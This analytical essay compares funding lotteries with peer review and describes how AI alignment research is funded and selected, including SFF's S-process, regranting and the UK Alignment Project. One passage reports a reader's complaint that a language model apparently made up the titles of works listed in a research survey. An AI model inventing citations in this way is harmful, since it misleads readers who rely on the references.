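One study has used a draw to measure scientific output. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers whose proposals had entered the New Zealand draw. Because the winners were chosen at random, any later difference between winners and losers should come from the grant or from luck. After an average of 3.8 years, winners had published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

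These intervals are wide enough to be compatible with a grant raising publications by a third or lowering them by a quarter. Everyone in the comparison had passed the same review, so the study tests whether winning money helps, not whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel.

To compare the two methods directly, a funder would need to run a trial that assigns proposals at random to a lottery or to ordinary review. No such trial appears to have reported results or to be clearly under way. Sample size is a large part of the problem. Judging by the width of the interval for publications, a study like Barnett's would need about 2,600 researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference. A trial of selection methods would probably need more, since both groups would receive money and the difference would be smaller.

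The British Academy has asked Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, two of the researchers behind the New Zealand study, to analyse the Academy's own results. *The Experimental Research Funder's Handbook*, from the Research on Research Institute, includes a checklist for funders running their own experiments. *Assessment lotteries*, a guide from CoARA, a coalition that promotes reform of research assessment, describes the effect of lotteries as largely unknown.

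### How much effort a competition uses up

Lotteries might also help science by saving researchers' time. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* estimates that writing one proposal takes 25 to 50 days. At success rates of 10 to 25 per cent, researchers spend 100 to 500 working days on proposals for each project funded. In one extreme case, a private call in computer science received 1,090 applications for two awards worth $120,000 in total, so the applicants as a group lost more than they gained if the average application cost over $110 to write.

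Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, explain with a model why applicants spend so much. A researcher has a project of scientific value v and chooses how strong a proposal to write. A proposal of strength x brings the researcher an expected payoff of

(v₀ + v) · η(x) − (1 − k) · c(v, x)

Here η(x) is the chance of funding, and v₀ is the private value of winning a grant, such as a promotion. The term c is the research the applicant gives up to write the proposal. It rises with the strength of the proposal and falls with the quality of the project, because better projects are easier to write about. The applicant recovers a fraction k of c, because writing sharpens their ideas.

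Suppose a panel ranks proposals without error and funds the best 15 per cent. The winners must write proposals strong enough that nobody with a weaker project finds it worthwhile to compete. The researcher who only just wins spends effort on the proposal equal to the whole value of the grant. Researchers with better projects keep some of that value because the same proposal takes them less effort. If the funder makes fewer grants, the winners' projects are closer in value and every winner keeps less of the grant's value. As the number of grants falls towards one among many applicants, the effort wasted on proposals approaches the full value of the funded research.

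In a partial lottery, the funder might let 45 per cent of proposals qualify and fund a third of those at random, so that 15 per cent still win. More proposals qualify, so the standard is lower, and a qualifying proposal has only a one in three chance of funding. Both changes reduce the effort applicants are willing to make. The table applies Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative settings to a panel that makes no errors. Projects are worth between 0.25 and 1, valuable ones are rare, and k is one third.

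| | Competition, 15% funded | Lottery, 45% qualify and 15% funded |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a funded project | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Wasted effort per grant, no private reward | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Wasted effort per grant, private reward of 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Net gain | −0.04 | 0.09 |

The lottery funds less valuable projects but leaves science better off, because the effort it saves is worth more than the quality it loses. When a grant also brings the private reward of a promotion, the competition does net harm. Researchers still enter because they value the promotion, even though it adds nothing to science.

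With the same settings, a pure lottery without proposals would do better still, because its average project would be worth 0.5 and nobody would waste any effort. This assumes that every project has some value and that the number of applicants stays the same. A draw with no standard would attract people with worthless projects. Even with a quality threshold, about 500 more people a year applied to the British Academy after it introduced the draw. Gross and Bergstrom did not base their numbers on data, so the table only illustrates the mechanism. They also suggest funding researchers for their past success instead of for proposals.

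The evidence from New Zealand does not fit the prediction. Most of the applicants Liu and colleagues surveyed said the lottery had not changed the time they spent on their application. The model may still be right about the long run. Gross and Bergstrom describe established competitions, in which applicants have learned how much effort is worthwhile, whereas Explorer Grants were new. Applicants also still had to persuade reviewers on both criteria, and they may not have known how high the standard was. But a funder cannot count on saving applicants time by adding a draw after the usual review.

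The distribution of costs supports this caution. In the Australian competition that Avin discusses, applicants bore 85 per cent of the cost, and review and administration made up the rest. A draw that replaces only the last part of the panel's work therefore saves only part of the remaining 15 per cent.

Shorter applications could save much more, and the funder might lose little information. The Australian proposals were 80 to 120 pages long. Researchers who surveyed the applicants found no link between extra preparation time and success, and calculated that ten more days of work would raise the chance of funding by at most 2.8 per cent. They suggested that reviewers' accuracy rises with more information up to a point and then falls. Applications to Austria's 1000 Ideas are only seven pages long, and 84 per cent of the award holders who answered the survey were very satisfied with the format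 and length. The German teaching scheme goes furthest, since applicants who lose the draw have written only a short outline.

### AI-written applications

Language models have made proposals much easier to write. Applications to 12 funders in seven research systems rose by 57 per cent between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2025, according to figures from Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon reported in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*. Rees and Wilsdon also warn of "quality compression", in which proposals become harder to tell apart. Wilsdon predicts in Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* that grant review will collapse unless funders find new ways to manage demand and assess quality.

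Making proposals easier to write does not necessarily save researchers' time. In Gross and Bergstrom's model with a faultless panel, a tool that reduces the effort of writing every proposal by the same proportion leaves the total wasted effort unchanged, because applicants use it to write stronger proposals. The tool may also help people with weak projects most. A competition would then be worse at separating strong projects from weak ones, since it relies partly on good ideas being easier to write about.

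Both developments strengthen the case for drawing lots among similar proposals, but no funder appears to have introduced a lottery for this reason in 2025 or 2026. 404 Media reports that the US National Institutes of Health instead limited how many applications a researcher may submit each year, after some had used AI tools to send more than 40 in a single round. It also stopped accepting proposals that AI had substantially developed. Rees and Wilsdon consider such bans impossible to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*, they advise funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the researchers and their past work. This resembles Gross and Bergstrom's alternative to a lottery, and it would make it harder for newcomers to get funding.

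AI-written proposals could also weaken the kind of lottery Avin simulated, which relies on newcomers to propose varied projects. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that a study of 5,700 confidential American proposals and 131,000 awards linked language model use to more generic ideas that often repeat earlier projects.

### Draws among proposals that reviewers have approved

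Avin's mixed rule, *triage*, awards half of the grants by lottery among proposals that reviewers cannot judge. The real schemes mostly draw among proposals that reviewers have judged and liked. In New Zealand, a reviewer has to be convinced that a project is viable before it can enter the draw. The Swiss draw covers proposals that a large panel has scored and found nearly equal. Heyard and colleagues' basic model assumes the same random error for every proposal, so it does not treat a proposal's quality as more uncertain when the panel is divided, though they describe an extension that lets the error vary.

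The Austrian programme looks for radical ideas, but its first stage is a strict filter. In one recent call, 50 to 60 of about 220 proposals scored high enough to go straight to two jury members. About ten more had divided the board. The remaining 150 could reach the jury only if a jury member chose to read them. One board member told the evaluators that the fund supports an idea "despite it being risky" because the possible benefit is large, so somebody has to recognise that benefit.

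Some unfamiliar projects probably pass these filters. The Austrian reviewers said that they often found ideas outside their own field more exciting, and that they were more critical of work close to their own. Boudreau and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment. But the draw still excludes projects that reviewers understand too little to approve, and those projects provide much of the advantage of *triage* in the simulations.

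The German teaching scheme comes closest to including them, because it holds its draw before anyone has assessed the ideas. But its reviewers then read the full proposals and can reject any they do not understand. To test Avin's claim, a funder would have to let reviewers answer "I cannot judge this", hold a separate draw among the proposals that received this answer, and compare the results of the drawn projects with those of the projects that reviewers chose. None of the schemes described here does this.

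## Who funds AI alignment research, and how do they choose?

A few philanthropists supply most of the grant money for AI alignment research, and the people they employ or invite choose the projects by judgement. No alignment funder appears to have selected research by lottery, pure or partial. Some donors in this field have entered donor lotteries, which select a donor rather than a project. Several people pool their money, and a draw weighted by their contributions determines who decides where it all goes. Someone who puts $5,000 into a pool of $100,000 has a 5 per cent chance of directing the whole sum. The winner then chooses projects by judgement.

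### Where the money comes from

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for applicants and donors, has the fullest recent figures. They cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training as well as alignment research, and many are best guesses from public information. The table lists the larger funders, with the average grant size where the digest gives the number of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
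|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | $1.8M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | Not known | Not known | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | $390,000 | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Not known | Not known | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $26,000 | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | None | None | $250M |
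| Lightcone Commons | None | None | None | $20M |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 total. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026 as Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation expand. Together, the three would still provide about 90 per cent of the money.

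The funders are also less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and has offered half of the first $20 million for Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors share grants. Moskovitz has offered that platform about $5 million. At least two of Tallinn's advisers in SFF's 2025 round, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons.

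The estimates for 2026 are rough. The bulletin's estimate for Longview is twice the increase shown on Longview's website over the first half of the year. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation draws on a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and even its work on AI includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving may be too low, since it leaves out any grants that the organisation did not publish. None of the figures includes what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

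Data on how the money divides among agendas are weaker still, because none of these funders appears to publish its spending by agenda. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies the 89 organisations SFF recommended, based on their websites, and assigns 86 per cent of the money to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. Much of the AI share paid for something other than alignment research. The two largest recommendations went to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts, and the AI Policy Institute. To find out whether one agenda receives ten times as much as another, somebody would have to classify nearly 600 grants from 2025 by hand, and the result would still leave out grants from Longview and Macroscopic.

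### Who decides

| Funder | Who chooses the projects | Published success rate | Can an individual apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its staff | None found | In some calls |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, guided by invited recommenders | None found | Only through a sponsoring charity |
| Lightcone Commons | Donors, who may follow evaluators | First results due in late October 2026 | Yes |
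| Manifund | Individual regrantors and donors | None found | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed in 2026) | Its fund managers | None found | Yes, until it closed |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Expert reviewers, a board and the co-funders | About 7.5 per cent | No |

Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety and usually finds projects to fund through its own research. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for trainees who want to join the technical team, the work includes assessing how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, interviewing outside experts, and persuading researchers to take up neglected work. Avin's simulated funder only chose among the proposals it received. An active funder can direct researchers to an empty part of the landscape, but only if its staff or advisers already know enough about that part to think it important.

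Open Philanthropy also invites proposals. Through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend about $40 million in five months, on anything from credits for using AI models to new research organisations. It encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply. Staff drew up the list of topics with technical advisers, so the call was more open to new people than to new agendas. A later call on AI governance, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, was open to individuals from any country until January 2026.

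### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

SFF has a more unusual procedure, which it calls the S-process (S stands for simulation). Several recommenders value each grant separately, and a computer program then works out who gets what:

1. The applicant fills in a form that doubles as a request for a "speculation grant". Speculators, whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen, can approve these early grants from budgets of their own.
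2. Approval guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application. In past rounds, over 95 per cent of the applications they evaluated had a speculation grant.
3. Each recommender skims all of these applications and studies some of them closely. For each one they study, they enter the value of the first dollar, the total at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and, if they wish, the shape of the curve in between.
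4. The recommenders read one another's notes, vote on which topics to discuss, and revise their numbers.
5. Tallinn draws a similar curve for each recommender, stating how much he values the next dollar spent on that person's advice.
6. The program hands out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender whom Tallinn values most at that point, who passes it to the application they value most. Every payment lowers the value of the next one.
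7. Tallinn can adjust the results before he makes the grants.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from averaging a panel's scores. Suppose that three recommenders have $20,000 each and that two projects, P and Q, could each use up to $100,000. If a recommender gives the first dollar a value of v and the curve is a straight line, the next dollar is worth

v × (1 − money the project already has / $100,000)

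| | Value of P's first dollar | Value of Q's first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 9 |
| Cleo | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 3 | 7 |

Ana gives all her money to P because even after $20,000, another dollar there is worth 7.2 to her, while a dollar to Q is never worth more than 3. Ben and Cleo give theirs to Q, so P receives $20,000 and Q receives $40,000. If the funder followed the average curve, it would fund only Q until the value of another dollar there fell to 3, at about $57,000. P would end up with $2,000 and Q with $58,000.

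SFF intends this effect. According to a summary of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the procedure favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than projects that every recommender is excited to fund. The procedure resembles a golden ticket, except that Ana must support P from a limited budget. The outcome also depends on Tallinn, since P would receive nothing if he saw no value in Ana's advice.

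In 2025 Tallinn's choices mattered a great deal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve recommenders, six on a main track and three each on tracks about freedom and fairness. It expected each smaller track to direct $2 million to $4 million. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the freedom recommenders directed $14.0 million of the $34.3 million total and the fairness recommenders $1.8 million, presumably because Tallinn valued their advice differently. About a third of the listed grants were funded entirely through a single track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.6 million, nearly all through the freedom track. The round also used the method that would have left P with $2,000, allocating another $3.6 million through an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves.

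The 2026 process's weak point is how little time recommenders have. Mowshowitz, who has now been a recommender four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that more than 200 applications reached the recommenders that year, even after the speculators' filter. Each recommender is supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, which allows less than nine minutes per application even if none of that time goes to meetings. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt short of time. Recommenders under this pressure will probably rely on people and ideas they already know, so an unfamiliar project needs luck to find the one recommender who is enthusiastic about it.

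Lightcone Commons opens a similar procedure to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators may stick to subjects they understand and do not have to look at every application. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, which rewards them for winning donors' trust. They may do this through good judgement or by recommending what donors already like.

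### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals their own budgets to spend as they judge best, without a committee. Manifund has offered this since 2023. Its regrantors publish their grants and can complete one within days. In 2025, Manifund made more grants than Coefficient Giving, with about one member of staff and less than a sixtieth of the money.

A regrantor can support a project nobody else understands and look for people who would never have applied. Wang's study of conference papers found that a lone reviewer's enthusiasm added little information beyond the average score, but those reviewers, unlike regrantors, had no budget to manage and could not talk to the authors. No alignment funder appears to have published a comparison of regrantors' choices with a panel's.

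SFF's speculators and the "direct grantors" on Lightcone Commons are regrantors whose budgets depend partly on later decisions by others. Suppose a direct grantor gives a project $10,000. If the next funding round allocates $50,000 to the same project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project receives the other $40,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to spend. This rewards grantors for anticipating what the evaluators will approve. A grantor who keeps backing projects that no evaluator likes will run out of money, even if the projects are good. To soften this effect, Habryka encourages donors to refund part of the cost of grants that narrowly missed approval, and to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose past grants turned out well.

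### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has the selection process closest to ordinary grant review. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, and later contributions raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000.

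Nearly all the rejections came at the first stage, where applicants had 500 words for the problem, 500 for the results they expected to deliver and 200 for the budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the ability of the team to deliver. The published timetable left one week between the deadline and the shortlist. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with an AISI "research sponsor". A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the revised proposals, and 59 per cent succeeded.

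Roumbanis expected hurried reviewers to mistake unorthodox proposals for poor ones, and a one-week screen of short texts is that kind of review. But innovation was an explicit criterion, and the winning projects include work in economics and cognitive science. Each co-funder could also score proposals by its own criteria, so a project did not necessarily have to satisfy all of them. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the first stage removed weak proposals or unfamiliar ones.

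In February 2026 the government announced a second round for that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### Grants to independent researchers

For nine years, the Long-Term Future Fund was an important source of money for people working outside institutions. It offered grants of $5,000 to $200,000 and has made more than 820 since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $43,000. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an appeal for donations, estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten years of one person's work. At that rate, the average grant would support a researcher for about five months, although some grants paid for other things.

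The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026. Its fundraising appeal had described it as one of the only organisations that comprehensively supported early-stage researchers outside the major laboratories, helped people change careers and backed "weirder" projects. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other grantmakers have since set up large programmes for technical research and career changes. Both statements may have been true when made, but a large programme does not necessarily take the same risks on unknown people. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million, which the LTFF gave away every three months on average. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, also began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026 and expects to give about $4 million that year.

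Elsewhere, independent researchers often need an organisation to receive the money. The Alignment Project requires an academic institution, a charity or a company. SFF requires a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts a grant on someone else's behalf. SFF's 2025 list includes $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor, which together make up 2 per cent of the round. Lightcone Commons can itself act as the sponsor for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable.

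None of these funders appears to offer independent researchers automatic renewal. Past SFF grantees must submit a new application, and the recommenders change from round to round, so a researcher who had one recommender's support may next face recommenders who have never heard of the work. A round also takes six to eight months, longer than the average Long-Term Future Fund grant lasted. Speculation grants exist partly to provide money sooner, and most recipients get it within a month of approval.

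Researchers rejected by one funder can try another, and this is becoming easier. Lightcone Commons has imported recent applications to the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, so its evaluators may reconsider a project without a new application. But sharing applications helps most if evaluators disagree with one another, and some people advise several funders. A university scientist who loses a grant usually keeps a salary for a while, whereas an independent researcher may have only savings. No alignment funder seems to track how many rejected applicants carry on, join an organisation or leave the field.

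### What funders know about their unusual grants

Several of these funders say they want to support unusual work, but they have published little about how it turned out. Mowshowitz expects the problem to grow as employees of AI companies start giving away their wealth. He predicts that new donors will, by default, fund low-risk, easily understood projects or rely on cautious intermediaries that all make the same mistakes. His opinion is informed, but he has a stake in it because he is promoting a platform intended to do better.

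A small programme outside the field offers more direct evidence of short-sighted review. ACX Grants, which the blogger Scott Alexander runs for projects of many kinds, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the programme turned down some great ideas because its evaluators could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Those applicants resembled Avin's invisible newcomers. The announcement does not give their number, and alignment funders do not appear to publish their reasons for refusal in a way that would let anyone count similar cases.

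The Long-Term Future Fund went a long time without reporting its grants before it closed. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a departing chair had already said that the wider community had little insight into how it operated. AISI requires a final report from each grantee, but most of the funded projects are still under way. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) promises an outside evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once it has made enough grants to assess. No alignment funder seems to have commissioned a study like the Austrian one of 1000 Ideas, which surveyed both funded and rejected applicants and compared the two groups' publications.

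## How should an alignment funder divide its money, if the models are right?

A funder that trusts the models should split its budget between a competition and small, steady grants, as long as most newcomers to alignment start inside existing agendas and a small grant pays for useful work. If many newcomers start outside those agendas, a lottery does about as well as steady grants. A funder that expects little time before advanced AI should put more of its money into the competition. Avin does not discuss alignment, and neither does Sakamoto in *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, so applying their simulations to this field relies on inferences, some of them weak.

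| Quantity | In the models | In alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct projects | The lottery beat peer review with 10,000 or more | Unknown, and it depends on how finely one divides the agendas |
| Vision range | The lottery beat peer review at two or three steps | Unmeasured |
| Influx rate q | Steady grants beat a draw below about 0.2 | Probably low |
| Length of support | Two to seven years per project (Avin) | Often less than a year for independent researchers |
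| Horizon | 50 years (Avin), or 50 steps of no stated length (Sakamoto) | A few years to several decades, depending on the forecast |

### How many projects are there?

Avin warns that not every field is broad enough for his results to apply. The best available map of alignment research is an annual survey of its agendas, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. Its *Orthodox Problems* (2025) page lists 24 agendas that could address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six for corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. To use invented numbers, if the field had 50 agendas with 200 distinct projects in each, it would have 10,000 projects. A funder that drew finer distinctions between projects could easily count ten times as many.

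The number of projects per researcher may matter more than the total number of projects. Suppose that 500 people work on alignment and that there are 10,000 projects, or 20 per researcher. The landscapes in Avin's article were far less crowded, with 200 projects per researcher. The large grid in his preprint was about as crowded, with 22, and the lottery clearly did best there. On the preprint's small grid, which had seven projects per researcher, the funding rules hardly differed. Alignment would be that crowded if it had only 3,500 projects.

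The counts of agendas suggest that researchers cover the landscape unevenly, but don't prove that they have neglected corrigibility. One person may work on one agenda and a hundred on another, and a problem may attract few agendas because few people have good ideas about it. The survey also contains errors. One reader of *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025* (2025) complained in a comment that a language model seemed to have made up the titles of the three works listed for their organisation.

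An earlier edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, says that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. This fits Avin's changing landscape better than a fixed one, though the cause may be different. In his model, only discoveries on the map change the value of other projects, whereas in alignment a new kind of AI system can change the value of many projects at once, regardless of which ones a funder supported. It can also devalue finished work, which Avin's total counts at full value for the rest of the fifty years.

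### Can anyone see the height of the landscape?

In Avin's model, reviewers know exactly how valuable each finished project was, but alignment funders don't have this information. They most want to know whether a method will work on AI systems more capable than today's, and nobody can test that yet. As substitutes, they can count papers and citations or check whether a method works on current systems.

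Some agendas produce substitutes of this kind much faster than others. One example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes a version that gives up on complete reverse-engineering and applies lightweight tools to practical problems, such as detecting a system's hidden goals. Its stated aim is "immediate, measurable impact". A funder can learn within months whether such a project did what it promised. A project on the behaviour of systems that do not exist yet gives no comparable feedback, even if it is more valuable. Reviewers' vision range may therefore be much longer in some directions than in others.

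If nobody could recognise a valuable result even after seeing it, the models would offer a funder almost no guidance. Researchers could not tell which neighbouring project was better, so they could not climb the landscape. Sakamoto's competition would reward people for results that only looked good. Every funding rule would lead to projects of about average value, so the funder should use the cheapest. Alignment researchers are probably not in that position, since they can at least find mistakes in one another's arguments and experiments. But the less a funder trusts its measures of success, the less it should rely on past results when awarding the next grant.

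### Where do newcomers start?

Many people enter alignment research through fellowships, in which a mentor with an established agenda supervises their first project. In Sakamoto's terms, they start beside an existing researcher, even if they trained as physicists or economists. The share of applicants from other disciplines would therefore overstate q. A better measure is the share of applicants whose first project lies outside every existing agenda.

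Even that share is hard to measure precisely. Suppose a funder finds that 12 of 60 new applicants, or 20 per cent, propose something outside the existing agendas. With so few applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 32 per cent, well to either side of the threshold. Steady grants are then the safer choice, because in Sakamoto's simulations a lottery in a closed field could lose far more than it ever gained in an open one.

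Sakamoto treats q as a fixed property of a discipline, but a funder can change it. The UK's Alignment Project, for instance, funds work in economics and cognitive science. A researcher who comes to alignment through such a call with their own question is closer to the model's outsider than a physicist who joins a mentor's team. Recruiting these people can partly replace steady grants, since both keep researchers spread over the landscape. In the simulations, the best competitive share under steady grants rises with q, because newcomers supply more of the variety themselves.

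### How long does support last?

In Avin's model, researchers always have enough money to finish a project, but the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant would have paid for only about five months of work. A funder that held a lottery that often would interrupt most projects.

Suppose a project takes two years, the funder can afford to support half of its researchers at any time, and it holds a draw every six months. A researcher who wins the first draw must win the next three to finish on schedule, so only one in eight would. If winners kept their money for the full two years, they would all finish, at the same annual cost. Fewer places would open at each draw, and unsuccessful applicants would wait longer for another chance, but a funder that uses a lottery should still hold one draw per project rather than one at each renewal.

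### How much time is there?

A funder that expects advanced AI within a few years cares most about results that arrive before then. In Sakamoto's model of a closed discipline with steady grants, the best share of money to award by competition was 60 to 80 per cent in the short term and 20 to 40 per cent in the long term. If one step of the model is a year, even the short term could be longer than an alignment funder plans for, which suggests a competitive share of 60 to 80 per cent.

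Avin's fifty-year totals are even less useful to such a funder, because some alignment funders expect to run out of time when the results under different funding rules have hardly begun to differ. Suppose that grants of two, three, four, five, six and seven years are equally common. A community of 50 researchers would then finish about 38 projects in the first five years, but the funder would have selected only about four of them, because the rest were already under way when the simulation began. After ten years the community would have finished about 95 projects, and the funder would have selected about 45 of them.

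Most funders are unsure when advanced AI will arrive, and can weight late results by the probability that they will be ready before then. Suppose one project yields 10 units of value within two years and another yields 30 after ten. If the second result is worthless once advanced AI exists, the second project is better only if the chance that advanced AI is at least ten years away exceeds one in three.

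If advanced AI takes longer to arrive, later funders will also have time to pay for exploration, which is a further reason to spend today's money on quick results. But exploration now can help those funders decide where to look, so the prospect of later funding reduces the value of early exploration without eliminating it. The case for quick results also depends on reviewers being able to recognise the agendas that will succeed soon. If they can't, a short horizon is not a reason for more competition.

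### A budget of $10 million

Suppose an alignment funder has $10 million a year. It spends $7 million on proposals that experts have assessed, a competitive share of 70 per cent, and keeps $3 million for independent researchers. Sixty of these researchers pass a basic screen. Dividing the money equally gives each of them $50,000. If useful work costs at least $80,000, all 60 grants are too small, but a lottery can give 37 of the researchers $80,000 each.

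The table shows how the result depends on that minimum. The fourth column applies if the funder holds a new draw every year and researchers leave the field the first time they lose.

| Minimum cost of useful work | People doing useful work under equal grants | People doing useful work under a draw | Average funded years before the first loss | Cost of paying all 60 the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
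| $40,000 | 60 | 60 | Nobody loses | $2.4M |
| $50,000 | 60 | 60 | Nobody loses | $3.0M |
| $60,000 | 0 | 50 | 5.0 | $3.6M |
| $80,000 | 0 | 37 | 1.6 | $4.8M |
| $100,000 | 0 | 30 | 1.0 | $6.0M |
| $150,000 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 | $9.0M |

Equal grants of $50,000 are enough for everybody if each project needs no more than that, and for nobody if each needs more. Real research rarely has such a sharp cutoff. If $80,000 is a year's salary, $50,000 pays for seven and a half months, and 60 such grants buy about as much working time as 37 full-year grants. The shorter grants are useless only if the work can't be divided, for example because people need most of a year to learn the subject or because an experiment requires expensive computing. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, whose average grant was smaller than $50,000, evidently thought that sums of this size could be useful.

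A funder can also raise the equal grants by spending less on competitive ones. Paying all 60 researchers $80,000 would cost $4.8 million and leave 52 per cent of the budget for competitive grants. That is less than the best short-term share in Sakamoto's closed discipline and more than the best long-term share. Equal grants of $100,000 would leave 40 per cent, the top of the long-term range. A funder with a short horizon, which wants to keep at least 60 per cent for competitive grants, can pay each researcher at most $67,000. One with a long horizon could keep as little as 20 per cent and pay each researcher $133,000.

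Costs also differ between people. If half of the 60 need $40,000 and the other half need $80,000, the funder could pay the first group in full for $1.2 million and draw lots among the second, supporting 52 people in all. Applicants who knew this would have a reason to ask for less than they need, so the funder would have to check their budgets.

If the researchers differ in ability, the funder could rank the 60 and support the top 37 instead of drawing lots. The gain is modest because most of them get money either way. If real quality and scoring errors both follow a bell curve, as assumed earlier, ranking by scores that are nine tenths noise would raise the winners' average quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. Scores that are half noise would raise it by about 0.4. That may be worth having if reviewers have already read the applications for the screen, but it would hardly justify a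 separate round of review. The benefit would be larger if a few researchers are far better than everyone else and reviewers can recognise them.

### One funder among several

The models have only one funder, so their competitive share is the share of the whole field's money that is awarded by competition. The larger funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $540 million to AI safety in 2025, and a funder with $10 million has less than 2 per cent of that. Suppose that the other funders award 95 per cent of their money by competition and that the best share for the field is 70 per cent. If the small funder also awarded 70 per cent of its own budget by competition, the field's share would barely change. If the models are right, it would do more good by spending all $10 million on steady grants, though even that would lower the field's competitive share only from 95 to 93 per cent.

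The split of $7 million and $3 million therefore suits a funder that supplies most of a field's money, or one whose fellow funders already keep the right balance. A small funder should first find out what the others don't fund. That is difficult without figures for spending by research agenda, but the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund may have left a gap in support for people outside institutions.

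On the other hand, several funders with different tastes may already provide the variety that a lottery is meant to bring. Suppose each funder can judge a different, randomly scattered tenth of the landscape, about as much as Avin's reviewers see at the start with a vision range of two steps. Three such funders together could judge 27 per cent of it, and five could judge 41 per cent. A single panel in Avin's model would need a vision range of four or five steps to see that much, and at that range he no longer claims that a pure lottery beats peer review.

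Real alignment funders are less varied than this, since some share advisers and one supplies most of the money. Five funders who know the same tenth of the landscape see no more of it than one would. A smaller funder with unusual knowledge can add a lot of variety for its size, but it can't follow up many discoveries without help from larger funders.

### Projects that do harm

No project in either model is worth less than zero, so the worst a funder can do is waste a grant. A real grant for alignment research can also do damage, for instance if a better understanding of how AI systems learn helps developers build dangerous capabilities sooner.

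A few harmful projects can remove most of the benefit of a lottery. Suppose that 90 of 100 unfamiliar proposals are worth 30 each and the other ten are harmful, worth −200 each. A random winner is then worth 7 on average. If reviewers catch half of the harmful proposals and wrongly reject nine of the good ones, the average rises to about 17. Equal grants have the same problem, so funders should screen proposals for harm before using either method. Steady grants also need a rule for stopping, in case a harmless project becomes dangerous as it develops.

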